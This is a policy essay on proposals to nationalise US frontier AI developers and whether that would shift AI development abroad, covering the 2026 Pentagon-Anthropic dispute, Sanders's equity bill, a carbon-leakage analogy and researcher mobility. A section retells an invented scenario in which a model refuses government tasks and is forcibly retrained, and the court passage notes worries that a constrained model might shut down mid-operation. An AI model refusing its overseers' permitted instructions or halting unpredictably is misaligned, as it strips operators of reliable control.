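# Would nationalising a leading AI developer push AI development abroad? The argument and the record of state-led technology projects

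## What would it mean to nationalise an AI developer?

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership of a private company, or control so complete that it amounts to ownership. Governments have done this to railways, coal mines, oil fields and banks. In 2026 American politicians began to discuss doing something like it to the companies that build artificial intelligence. Opponents answered that the most advanced work would then move to other countries, or that the United States would lose its lead over China. The strength of these objections depends partly on what an AI company consists of and how much of it a government could take.

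### What a frontier developer needs

The leading AI developers, or frontier developers, are the few companies able to build the most capable AI models of the day. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They need researchers and engineers who know how to train very large models, and enormous quantities of data, chiefly text and computer code. They also need compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A 2023 federal reporting rule applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion). Developers must spend a great deal of money on all of this before any customer pays, and they must keep spending because a model loses its value within months, when a better one appears.

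Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs as open-weight models. The larger ones need high-end servers, while the smallest can run on a laptop. A government that took over a company would get its secret weights, chips and contracts. It could not recall weights the company had already published or be sure of keeping the staff.

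### The forms of state control

Much of what governments do to AI companies falls short of ownership. Soft nationalisation is the usual name for growing state control, through contracts, licences, equity stakes or security rules, over a company that stays privately owned.

Reporting duties are the mildest form of state control. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models disclose their training plans and safety-test results. The order was revoked in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day procedure through which developers may give the government access to a model before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay on both countries' policies, adds that several AI executives reportedly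 feel they are expected to give early access anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. The government had already shown in June that it could stop a release, when it issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline for a time.

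A priority contract goes further, because the company may not refuse it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". An AI developer under such a contract would keep its owners and board but would have to serve the government on the government's terms. The Cairo Review's essay describes such measures as tools officials might use if a developer refused to allow certain uses, but does not report that officials have used them.

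An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. A small stake brings in money and perhaps some influence, but little power to give orders. The Trump administration has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in US Steel, and has discussed taking them in AI developers. A government with enough voting shares or directors to control the board can block a product launch or replace the chief executive. The US government has no such control at any frontier developer.

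The state owns and funds a contractor-operated laboratory, while a private company or university runs it. The United States has long organised its nuclear weapons laboratories this way. The arrangement has been proposed for AI but not adopted.

Outright seizure would give the state the whole company, but the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the bill would be large. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, more than four times the roughly $200 billion Congress spends each year on all research and development. The Cairo Review's essay lists further obstacles in liability, intellectual property and antitrust law. The business would also be hard to separate from other firms, because frontier developers depend on them for cloud contracts, chip orders and energy deals.

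The most drastic form is a single national project that absorbs the leading developers or deprives them of advanced computer chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might do the latter under the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. The president could direct the chips to one government project, leaving private companies without the hardware to train frontier models. The result could resemble nationalisation even though the companies' ownership would not change. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but that whether it is feasible in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme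 modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The government has not merged the developers into one.

By December 2026, the United States had used the weakest of these powers on its AI companies and talked about some of the stronger ones. The ranking is only rough, because a 5% shareholding is a form of ownership but gives the government less say over a model than a rule that lets officials block its release. The record of 2026 supports the conclusion of the Cairo Review's essay that the country is "not close to formal nationalization", that soft nationalisation has already begun, and that the real contest is over who decides when a model is safe to release.

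### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a $200 million agreement signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

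Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what followed on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

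Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and it won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and wreck a military operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which said the law does not cover "a contractor's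 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic puts its losses from the designation at billions of dollars of business.

The government wanted to set the terms of use for Anthropic's models, but it never tried to own the company. When Anthropic refused its terms, the government turned to other suppliers. That response works while other suppliers offer something comparable, but it would work badly against a developer whose model the military could not do without. There were hints of such dependence even during the dispute. According to reports in early June, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes indispensable, and this is the most plausible way for a dispute over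 contract terms to lead to a takeover.

### Proposals for public ownership

The idea of government shareholdings came partly from the industry. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) traces it to early 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to the administration. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", and under the scheme then in discussion the company would donate shares to the government. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks.

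In early July, news emerged that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure on the company. Altman suggested that the other leading developers each give 5% as well, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), interpreted the offer as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the companies and asked how the public would ever see the money. No completed transfer was publicly known by early December.

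On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put forward a bill called the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would make the largest AI companies pay a single tax, in shares, equal to half of their stock. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales, and Newsday notes that any new AI company reaching it would also owe the tax. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public received half of the AI business. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay every American more than $1,000. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people.

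Under the bill, a commission of seven, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it judged harmful. The plan Sanders first announced also gave the government equal representation on each company's board, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*. With half the votes, the commission could stop anything that needs a majority. It could usually pass its own proposals too, against scattered shareholders who seldom vote together, so the bill comes close to full nationalisation. Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that it would drive AI work offshore.

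The other frontier AI bills before Congress would not change who owns AI developers. Hashim and colleagues single out three: the FRONTIER Act of Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act of Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR has the strictest rules on releases, requiring a licence for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues mention no transfer of shares or assets in any of the three. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with AI far beyond human ability. This passing reference would not itself transfer ownership, but the Cairo Review's essay interprets it as an early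 sign of contingency planning.

### Why take over an AI company?

Advocates of nationalisation most often cite safety. In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig of the Singaporean bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Their case, which Khanna (2026) sets out and then disagrees with in *Who should own AI?*, is that advanced AI could help someone disable a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. Nuclear technology is also both useful and potentially catastrophic, and states keep it under their own control, so they suggest AI might deserve the same treatment.

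Khanna replies that uranium is a physical substance that guards can fence in and inspectors can count, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders. This is a good answer for models whose weights are public, but a weaker one for the newest models, whose weights are held in the data centres of a few companies. Khanna grants that the nuclear comparison has some force there. The need for secrecy is another argument for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign government without their own government's help.

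Baig and Annett also worry that a handful of firms are building systems on which whole economies may come to depend, and that this economic power turns into political power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and cites an Anthropic researcher who sees a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. But a takeover would move the firms' power to whoever runs the government. Sanders's commission is meant to keep that power at some distance from the president, though the president would still choose the nominees.

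The argument from public return is that the public should share in the profits, because public funds paid for decades of the underlying research and the models learned from what millions of people wrote. Baig and Annett make this case, as does Sanders, and OpenAI's own plan borrows from it. This argument least requires control, since non-voting shares would pay the same dividend. The argument from military need depends more on control, because a defence ministry has little use for dividends but wants assured access to the best models, without a supplier able to block their use during an operation.

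The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who is unconnected with the Senate bill, propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail commercially. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models are costly, age quickly and differ little from those that competitors give away. If investors abandoned the companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government turn them into national laboratories, with Congress overseeing the research and public utilities running the data centres. Pay would fall to civil service levels, and employees who objected could "go elsewhere". In such a rescue, unlike the seizure of a thriving company, staff would be choosing between a public salary and whatever a shrunken private market still offered. Neither company had failed by December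 2026.

Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control on much the same grounds. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it does not settle whether the grounds are sound this time. The grounds also call for different remedies. A government worried about pathogens needs authority over model releases, and one that wants income needs shares. Only the fear of private power, and perhaps the rescue of a failed company, points directly to public ownership.

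### How far ahead is the United States?

The risk a country takes by disrupting its own developers depends on its lead, the number of months by which its best models are ahead of a rival's. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026 that Chinese and open-source competitors were "only a few months behind" in substance, but they used this as a premise in an argument about profits and gave no measurement. One way to measure a lead is to count the months between an American model first reaching a given score on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. The result varies with the tests and covers only models that outsiders can try. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a select group of companies, so a comparison of public releases at that point would have missed the strongest American model and understated the lead.

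If the lead is indeed a few months, delay alone could erase most of it. A developer with a five-month lead that lost four months to a change of ownership would have one month left, even if every researcher and chip stayed in the country.

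## What does the displacement argument claim?

Most opponents of nationalisation think the United States would lose its lead in AI, but they differ on how. Some expect researchers and companies to go abroad. Others expect foreign customers to buy elsewhere, or a state-run laboratory to slow down while Chinese ones carry on as before. People often describe all of this as AI development "moving abroad", although much of it involves no movement.

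### The case against a takeover

The economist Tyler Cowen made the argument in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a column in The Free Press on 15 March 2026. According to its subtitle, governments find it tempting to put the brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't." TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises Cowen's objection as practical. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under central direction, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. He concludes that bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies behind the progress and hand the lead to competitors.

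Cowen also has doubts about what a country might do with a large lead. In the column's closing passage, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he offers the Vietnam War as a warning. For anyone who shares that worry, losing some of the lead is not necessarily all bad.

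Adam Thierer argues in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that government direction would weaken the private creativity, competition and investment that made the United States a technological leader. He draws on the history of regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board once set American airlines' routes and prices. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the agency, but Kahn concluded that the airlines had so much influence over it that only abolishing it would help consumers. In communications, licences and price controls protected monopolies, and markets stagnated. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's more recent use of its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

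These cases support the view that political control makes an industry slow and protective of its existing firms. They are weak evidence that it also drives work abroad, because domestic air routes and local broadcasting could not relocate. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that a government might back the wrong company. They recall headlines from the early internet in which journalists declared Yahoo the winner in search and asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A state with shares in either company would have had a reason to protect it from the firms that overtook it.

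*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, gives the fullest account of how a takeover might go wrong. In its thought experiment, whose details are invented, the government compels Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without its refusals. Some senior staff leave, investors lower their valuation of the company, and it can no longer afford the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows it further, and customers gradually leave. By the end the state controls the company, but the frontier has moved "to domestic competitors, to foreign labs, or diffused into open source".

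### Four claims in one argument

These writers rely on four claims, in different combinations:

- Relocation: people and firms leave the country.
- Customer loss: buyers switch to foreign suppliers.
- Slowdown: the state-run laboratory slows and its rivals do not.
- Rival acceleration: foreign governments and companies speed up in response.

Any of these claims could be true while the others were false. Only relocation and customer loss move anything from the United States to another country.

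A company that the government already owns cannot leave, so the displacement argument has to be about its employees, who can resign, its investors, who can put new money elsewhere, and other companies that fear being nationalised next. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing powers to stop a whole company from leaving, and that this would be easier than nationalising it. The departure of individuals is therefore a more plausible form of relocation than the departure of whole companies.

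Customers can leave more easily. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, gives the example of Europeans who already hesitate to use ChatGPT because they worry about privacy or about the US government cutting off their access. They would probably worry more if that government owned part of OpenAI. The post also predicts that ordinary models will eventually do nearly everything most people want. Buyers would then have little reason to insist on the best model, and would choose based on price and their trust in the company and government behind each model.

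This may well happen with everyday uses, but it is less likely where a small difference in quality is very valuable. Programmers at xAI reportedly used Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off, which jhallard takes as a sign that being even a few weeks behind in coding tools can matter.

Some of the switching would happen even without a takeover, and only the additional switching counts against nationalisation. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* quotes an exchange in which Todd Tucker, who favours public shareholdings, granted that they might lead people to prefer AI companies from their own country, but added that "we're already seeing some degree of that desire".

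Losing a customer to a foreign developer also doesn't move a laboratory abroad. Foreign development grows only if foreign developers use the new business to build better models. According to jhallard's account of the industry, they could do this in two ways. Use of a model produces feedback for training the next one, and revenue helps a company raise money for researchers and chips. Both effects would be smaller if the customer switched to a Chinese open-weight model and ran it on an American cloud service, because the cloud company would receive the payment and the model's developer might get neither money nor data.

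A slowdown at home would shrink the American lead even if AI development abroad did not speed up. Rival acceleration would mean more AI development abroad, because a foreign government might treat an American takeover as the start of a military project and spend more on AI. But that extra work would be new rather than moved from the United States.

The distinction matters for policy. Exit controls and higher pay might reduce relocation, and supply guarantees might reassure foreign customers, but none of these would help a laboratory that had enough researchers and spent six months getting permission to train a model.

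### Work may go to domestic competitors

When a government takes over one of several companies, the most convenient alternative for the company's staff and customers is usually another company in the same country. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can join Google without moving abroad, and a business that distrusts a state-owned Anthropic can buy from OpenAI. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the Pentagon had the same choice in its dispute with Anthropic.

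The country's lead depends on its best model, whoever builds it. The top American developers overtake one another on public tests within weeks or even days, according to jhallard. If the state took over the front-runner and ruined it, and the others were unaffected, the national lead would shrink by roughly the front-runner's lead over the next American company, perhaps a few weeks.

Nationalising one developer might also disrupt the others. A seizure would show investors that the government was prepared to do the same again, and jhallard expects them to lower their valuations of the whole sector, whichever company was seized first. This seems plausible for an industry that has promised to buy far more computing power than it can yet pay for. No one knows how large the effect would be, though it would presumably be smaller in the kind of rescue that Schneier and Sanders propose.

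How much work moves abroad therefore depends on how many companies the plan covers. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of every large AI company, so staff and customers who objected to state ownership would have to choose between small American firms and foreign ones. Merging all the leading developers into one national project would leave them even fewer options at home. A plan that looks fairer because it treats all the companies alike could send more work abroad than nationalising just one.

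Jhallard's essay ends with four situations the industry might settle into. Talent and capital leave for foreign or open-source projects in only one of them. In another, the government favours a chosen company, competition fades and the lead decays at home. In a third, several developers compete to please officials and the frontier stays American, though officials become worse at judging who is really ahead. In the fourth, which jhallard thinks may be the most likely in the long run, the government waits until AI has automated much of the research, then takes control of companies that no longer depend on staff who might quit.

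### The displacement rate

Climate economists measure a similar problem, called carbon leakage. When a country taxes or caps carbon emissions, some of its factories lose business to foreign ones, and emissions rise abroad. The carbon leakage rate is the increase in foreign emissions divided by the domestic cut. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 30 tonnes as a result, the rate is 30%.

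The displacement rate applies this idea to AI by dividing the foreign gain that a measure causes by the domestic loss that it causes. Suppose a takeover drives 100 researchers out of the company, of whom 70 join other American developers, 10 join foreign ones and 20 leave the field. The country has lost 30 researchers and foreign developers have gained 10, so the displacement rate is one-third. The rate uses the country's loss because the argument is about the country. Dividing by the company's loss of 100 would give 10%.

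The displacement rate could be quite different if it were based on chips, revenue or months of progress instead of researchers. AI development has no common measure like a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it comes from. The rate also leaves out the size of the domestic loss, so even a rate of 100% matters little if that loss is tiny.

Published estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. The review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found rates from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, across 25 modelling studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cited an estimate by Paltsev of 10.5% for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with a range of 5–15%. A draft of *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) put the rate for a Danish national carbon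 tax at around 70% and attributed it to the European Union's climate policies, which suggests that the rules around a country can matter as much as the country's own measure.

A rate above 100% means a measure backfires, because foreigners add more than the country has cut. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies provinces where banning Bitcoin mining would raise global emissions. The comparison with AI is loose, although mining is also a computing industry. A mining machine does the same calculation anywhere, and it pollutes more if it moves from a clean electricity grid to a dirty one. The rate for AI development would exceed 100% only if researchers became more productive by leaving, or if foreign governments responded with a large effort of their own.

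The assumptions behind the high estimates are more useful for AI than the estimates themselves. The IPCC reports a model by Babiker with leakage between 25% and 130%. The rates are high mainly because the model assumes that larger producers have lower unit costs, that firms respond strategically to one another, and that buyers regard the products as identical. The IPCC thought rates above 100% unlikely in real conditions. Frontier AI fits the first two assumptions rather well, because training a model is expensive while serving one more customer costs little, and because a few companies watch each other closely. The third assumption holds only for some uses. A high displacement rate is therefore conceivable in AI, though American controls on chip exports, which have no counterpart in Babiker's model, make it less likely.

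Chen and colleagues found that estimated leakage was 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered. One study in their review estimated leakage from lost competitiveness at 28% if the European Union acted alone and 3% if China joined. An American takeover would likewise displace less AI development if the countries where researchers and customers might go adopted similar controls. Chen and colleagues also describe leakage within a country, which occurs when a policy covers only some of the firms in a sector. The same thing happens when the state takes over one AI developer and its domestic competitors pick up the work.

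Studies conducted after carbon schemes began have produced less consistent results than the models. The studies Chen and colleagues reviewed found that investment had moved out of the areas covered by the European and Chinese schemes, but the evidence on trade in goods was mixed. If AI followed the same pattern, displacement would first appear in where companies chose to build new data centres, well before they closed existing ones.

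Leakage can also be negative. A carbon price encourages firms to invent cleaner methods, and when foreign firms adopt them, emissions fall abroad too. Similarly, AI developers who are behind learn from the leader, so they have less to learn if the leader slows.

### A simple model of a lead

A simple mathematical model shows how much this learning matters. The leader advances at speed s, measured in months of progress per calendar month, where a month of progress is what the leader achieves in one calendar month before any takeover. The follower advances at speed r through its own efforts, and it also learns from the leader by reading published research, hiring staff, imitating AI models or seeing what is possible. It has more to learn the further behind it is, so the model adds k times the gap to the follower's speed.

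Each month the gap grows by the leader's progress, s, and shrinks by the follower's, r + k × gap. It stops changing when the two are equal, at a gap of (s − r)/k.

Jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026. If this is the settled gap and the follower alone would move at half the leader's speed (s = 1 and r = 0.5), then k must be 0.5/7, or 1/14 per month. Each month, the follower makes half a month of progress from its own work and another half from learning, so it stays seven months behind. The value of r is a guess, and all the results below are illustrative.

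If a takeover cuts the leader's speed to 0.7, the settled gap falls to 0.2 × 14, or 2.8 months. The gap narrows gradually and is still about 4.6 months after a year. The follower also slows down. It makes 10.8 months of progress in that year instead of 12, and in the long run its speed falls to 0.7 too.

| What changes | Gap after one year | Follower's progress in that year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
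| Nothing | 7.0 months | 12.0 months | Gap stays at 7 |
| Leader slows to 0.7 | 4.6 months | 10.8 months | Gap settles at 2.8 |
| Leader slows to 0.7; follower learns nothing from it and keeps a speed of 1 | 3.4 months | 12.0 months | Follower overtakes after about 23 months |
| Leader slows to 0.7; follower's own effort rises from 0.5 to 0.65 | 3.4 months | 12.0 months | Gap settles at 0.7 |
| Leader slows to 0.4 | 2.2 months | 9.6 months | Follower overtakes after about 25 months |

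If the leader slows to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the leader loses 3.6 months of progress over the year and the follower loses 1.2, so the displacement rate is about −33%. The American lead shrinks by more than two months, but there is also less AI development abroad than there would have been without the takeover. This outcome would be a failure for anyone trying to beat China, though it might please those who want AI development to slow worldwide.

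The follower's own effort has to rise by nearly a third, from 0.5 to about 0.65, for it to do as well over the year as it would have done anyway. Researchers who emigrate, customers who switch and governments that spend more would all contribute, but evidence of a few departures would fall far short of showing a rise that large.

The follower is certain to overtake only if the leader's speed falls below r, the speed the follower can manage without copying anyone. How likely that is depends on r, which nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can observe directly. A follower that invents most of its own methods is a threat to a leader that slows even slightly, while one that mostly imitates will find progress harder as it catches up.

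The model also provides an argument for state control. A government laboratory would probably publish less and guard its model weights better, which would lower k. If secrecy halved what the follower learned, the leader could slow to a speed of 0.75 and still keep a seven-month lead. Advocates of nationalisation who stress security are in effect assuming that secrecy would make up for the leader's slower progress. They would have to show that it does not also slow the leader's own researchers, who learn from outsiders too.

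The model simplifies progress by giving the leader a constant speed, but jhallard argues that a better AI model helps its own developers write the software for the next one. If that effect is strong, a slowdown this year also reduces speed next year, and the figures in the table understate the damage. The same effect would help a follower that had nearly caught up.

### Do companies use the argument to escape rules?

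The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is sceptical of warnings about China. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the idea of a race with China, once used mainly to argue for deregulation, has come to support public investment, subsidies and export controls that favour the dominant companies. The institute complains that under this reasoning any restraint on corporate power is "recast as an impediment to national security interests". It adds that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries competitive.

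Redwood Research says that AI companies have already resisted regulation by threatening to relocate. It also believes the president could easily stop them from leaving. If so, the threat is mostly bluff, and politicians can discount it.

But the charge concerns motives, and a company may have a selfish reason for saying something true. The charge also fits some speakers better than others. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would be odd if its only aim were to keep the state out, unless the stake was a payment to be left alone. Evidence that companies have bluffed about relocation also does not weaken the claim that a state laboratory would be slow, because that claim does not depend on anyone's threat to leave.

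The sceptics' stronger point is that people have used the race with China to justify very different policies. The congressional commission that called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AI was also worried about China, and it wanted much more state involvement. Cowen starts from the same rivalry but wants the government to leave the companies alone. The rivalry alone doesn't determine who should own the companies, because that depends on which arrangement is faster, and by how much.

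### Would state involvement speed up AI?

Some advocates of public AI reject the premise that the state would slow AI development. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says that public AI "would bolster innovation". It cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has traced many American technologies to federal research programmes and national missions. It also warns that a few private companies will lose their innovative edge if they face neither competition nor regulation.

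Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, went through the paper line by line and disagreed with nearly all of it. Lockwood asks what would stop AI work from moving to countries without such regulation, some of which have plenty of space, power and money. Lockwood also says that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" hoped for in the paper do not exist in AI, and disputes that there is too little competition, saying companies compete so hard that many of their staff work more than 60 hours a week.

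Lockwood has the stronger argument on competition, at least for now, because companies that overtake one another every few weeks do not look like a comfortable oligopoly. If the advocates are right to fear monopoly, that is also a reason against the most drastic form of nationalisation, since a single national project would have no domestic competitor.

But Lockwood is too doubtful about the state's contribution. Mazzucato gives evidence that public money has often produced technologies that private companies then developed. Government and industry also work together in Lockwood's own field, where the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have built leading supercomputers for decades, largely through contractors.

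This evidence, however, concerns the state adding to private AI development rather than taking it over. The Vanderbilt paper uses "public AI" to mean publicly owned computing, data and models, together with regulation of private companies, which would continue to exist. A new public laboratory could speed up the country's AI development even if it were slower than OpenAI, because OpenAI would still be operating. A takeover replaces private work with public work, so the state-run laboratory would have to match the company it had absorbed just to keep the country's pace unchanged.

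## Would the researchers leave?

A government that takes over an AI company cannot make the company's researchers come to work. A frontier developer's staff are harder to take by force than its other assets, and they can more easily go elsewhere.

Much of what the researchers know is tacit knowledge, held by people and teams, that nobody can write down or seize. Jhallard explains that there is no settled recipe for training a leading model. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands, and a training run that should have gone well may disappoint until someone works out why. Few people can do this, and an expert in one part of the work cannot easily replace an expert in another.

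If a team's ability depends partly on its members having worked together, breaking up the team destroys some of that ability, so whoever hires the members does not gain all of it. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not rejoined the top American developers when jhallard wrote in early 2026. A foreign laboratory that recruits five people from a nationalised company may gain much less than the company loses. The displacement rate would then be low even though the damage at home was serious.

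Many of the most important researchers can afford to quit. According to jhallard, a surprising share of them already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about the mission and the problems they work on than about another million. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so they can easily move to another developer. Senior employees who disagreed with OpenAI about safety left to found Anthropic. They stayed in San Francisco, however, which suggests that researchers who quit tend not to go abroad.

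A takeover might also exclude foreign staff who wanted to stay. A US security clearance normally requires American citizenship, so classifying a company's central work would shut out many of the people doing it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised a similar difficulty for the company's foreign employees. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article, cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Some of these people have since become American citizens, so the figures overstate how many a citizenship rule would exclude.

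However, a government would not have to exclude foreign researchers, because it could own a company without classifying most of its research. Jhallard points out that officials could also use clearances and visas selectively, for instance by renewing visas faster for staff at companies that cooperate. That would steer foreign researchers towards approved American employers, although some would surely prefer to leave the country.

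### From coercion to lost speed

Jhallard's thought experiment about a takeover of Anthropic focuses mainly on staff. Jhallard, a former insider, invented the events but believes the mechanisms are real.

The first confrontation does the company little harm. The government uses its contract powers to get an existing model on its own terms, but within three months that model is no longer among the best. Officials then ask for the latest one. They get it, but it refuses tasks it classifies as automated killing or domestic surveillance. The refusals are trained into the weights, so removing an outside filter does not stop them. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model to remove the refusals.

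The staff react at this point, though at first nobody resigns. People work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves instead of taking the initiative. They finish retraining the model, but it takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended and object most to what the company has had to do. Managers reorganise their teams, new people take over systems they do not fully understand, and projects unrelated to the government are delayed too. Later, when the company's shares have lost much of their value, the employees who came for the money also start leaving.

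Several parts of jhallard's argument are plausible. The slowdown before the first resignation seems especially so, because no contract can specify how hard someone thinks about a problem. Counting departures or emigrants would miss the harm from that slowdown. But jhallard has no way of measuring how strong each effect is, and the full sequence is less likely than any single step in it.

In the scenario, the first researchers leave because they are ordered to do something they consider wrong. They might stay if the government held shares in the company but left its rules alone, and they might resign from a private company whose managers gave the same order. The scenario therefore gives more reason to expect researchers to leave over coercion than over government ownership.

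### Where elite researchers work

The best recent evidence on where AI researchers are is *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo began with data from 2019. Ma and Yang define elite researchers as people with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of them from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers and report their own careers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang processed the records with AI tools and had people check the results.

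They treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. The table compares their 2025 results with those for 2022. The exact shares for the two workforces come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Elite researchers working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
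| Elite researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates in the US for each US graduate in China | 46 | 30 |

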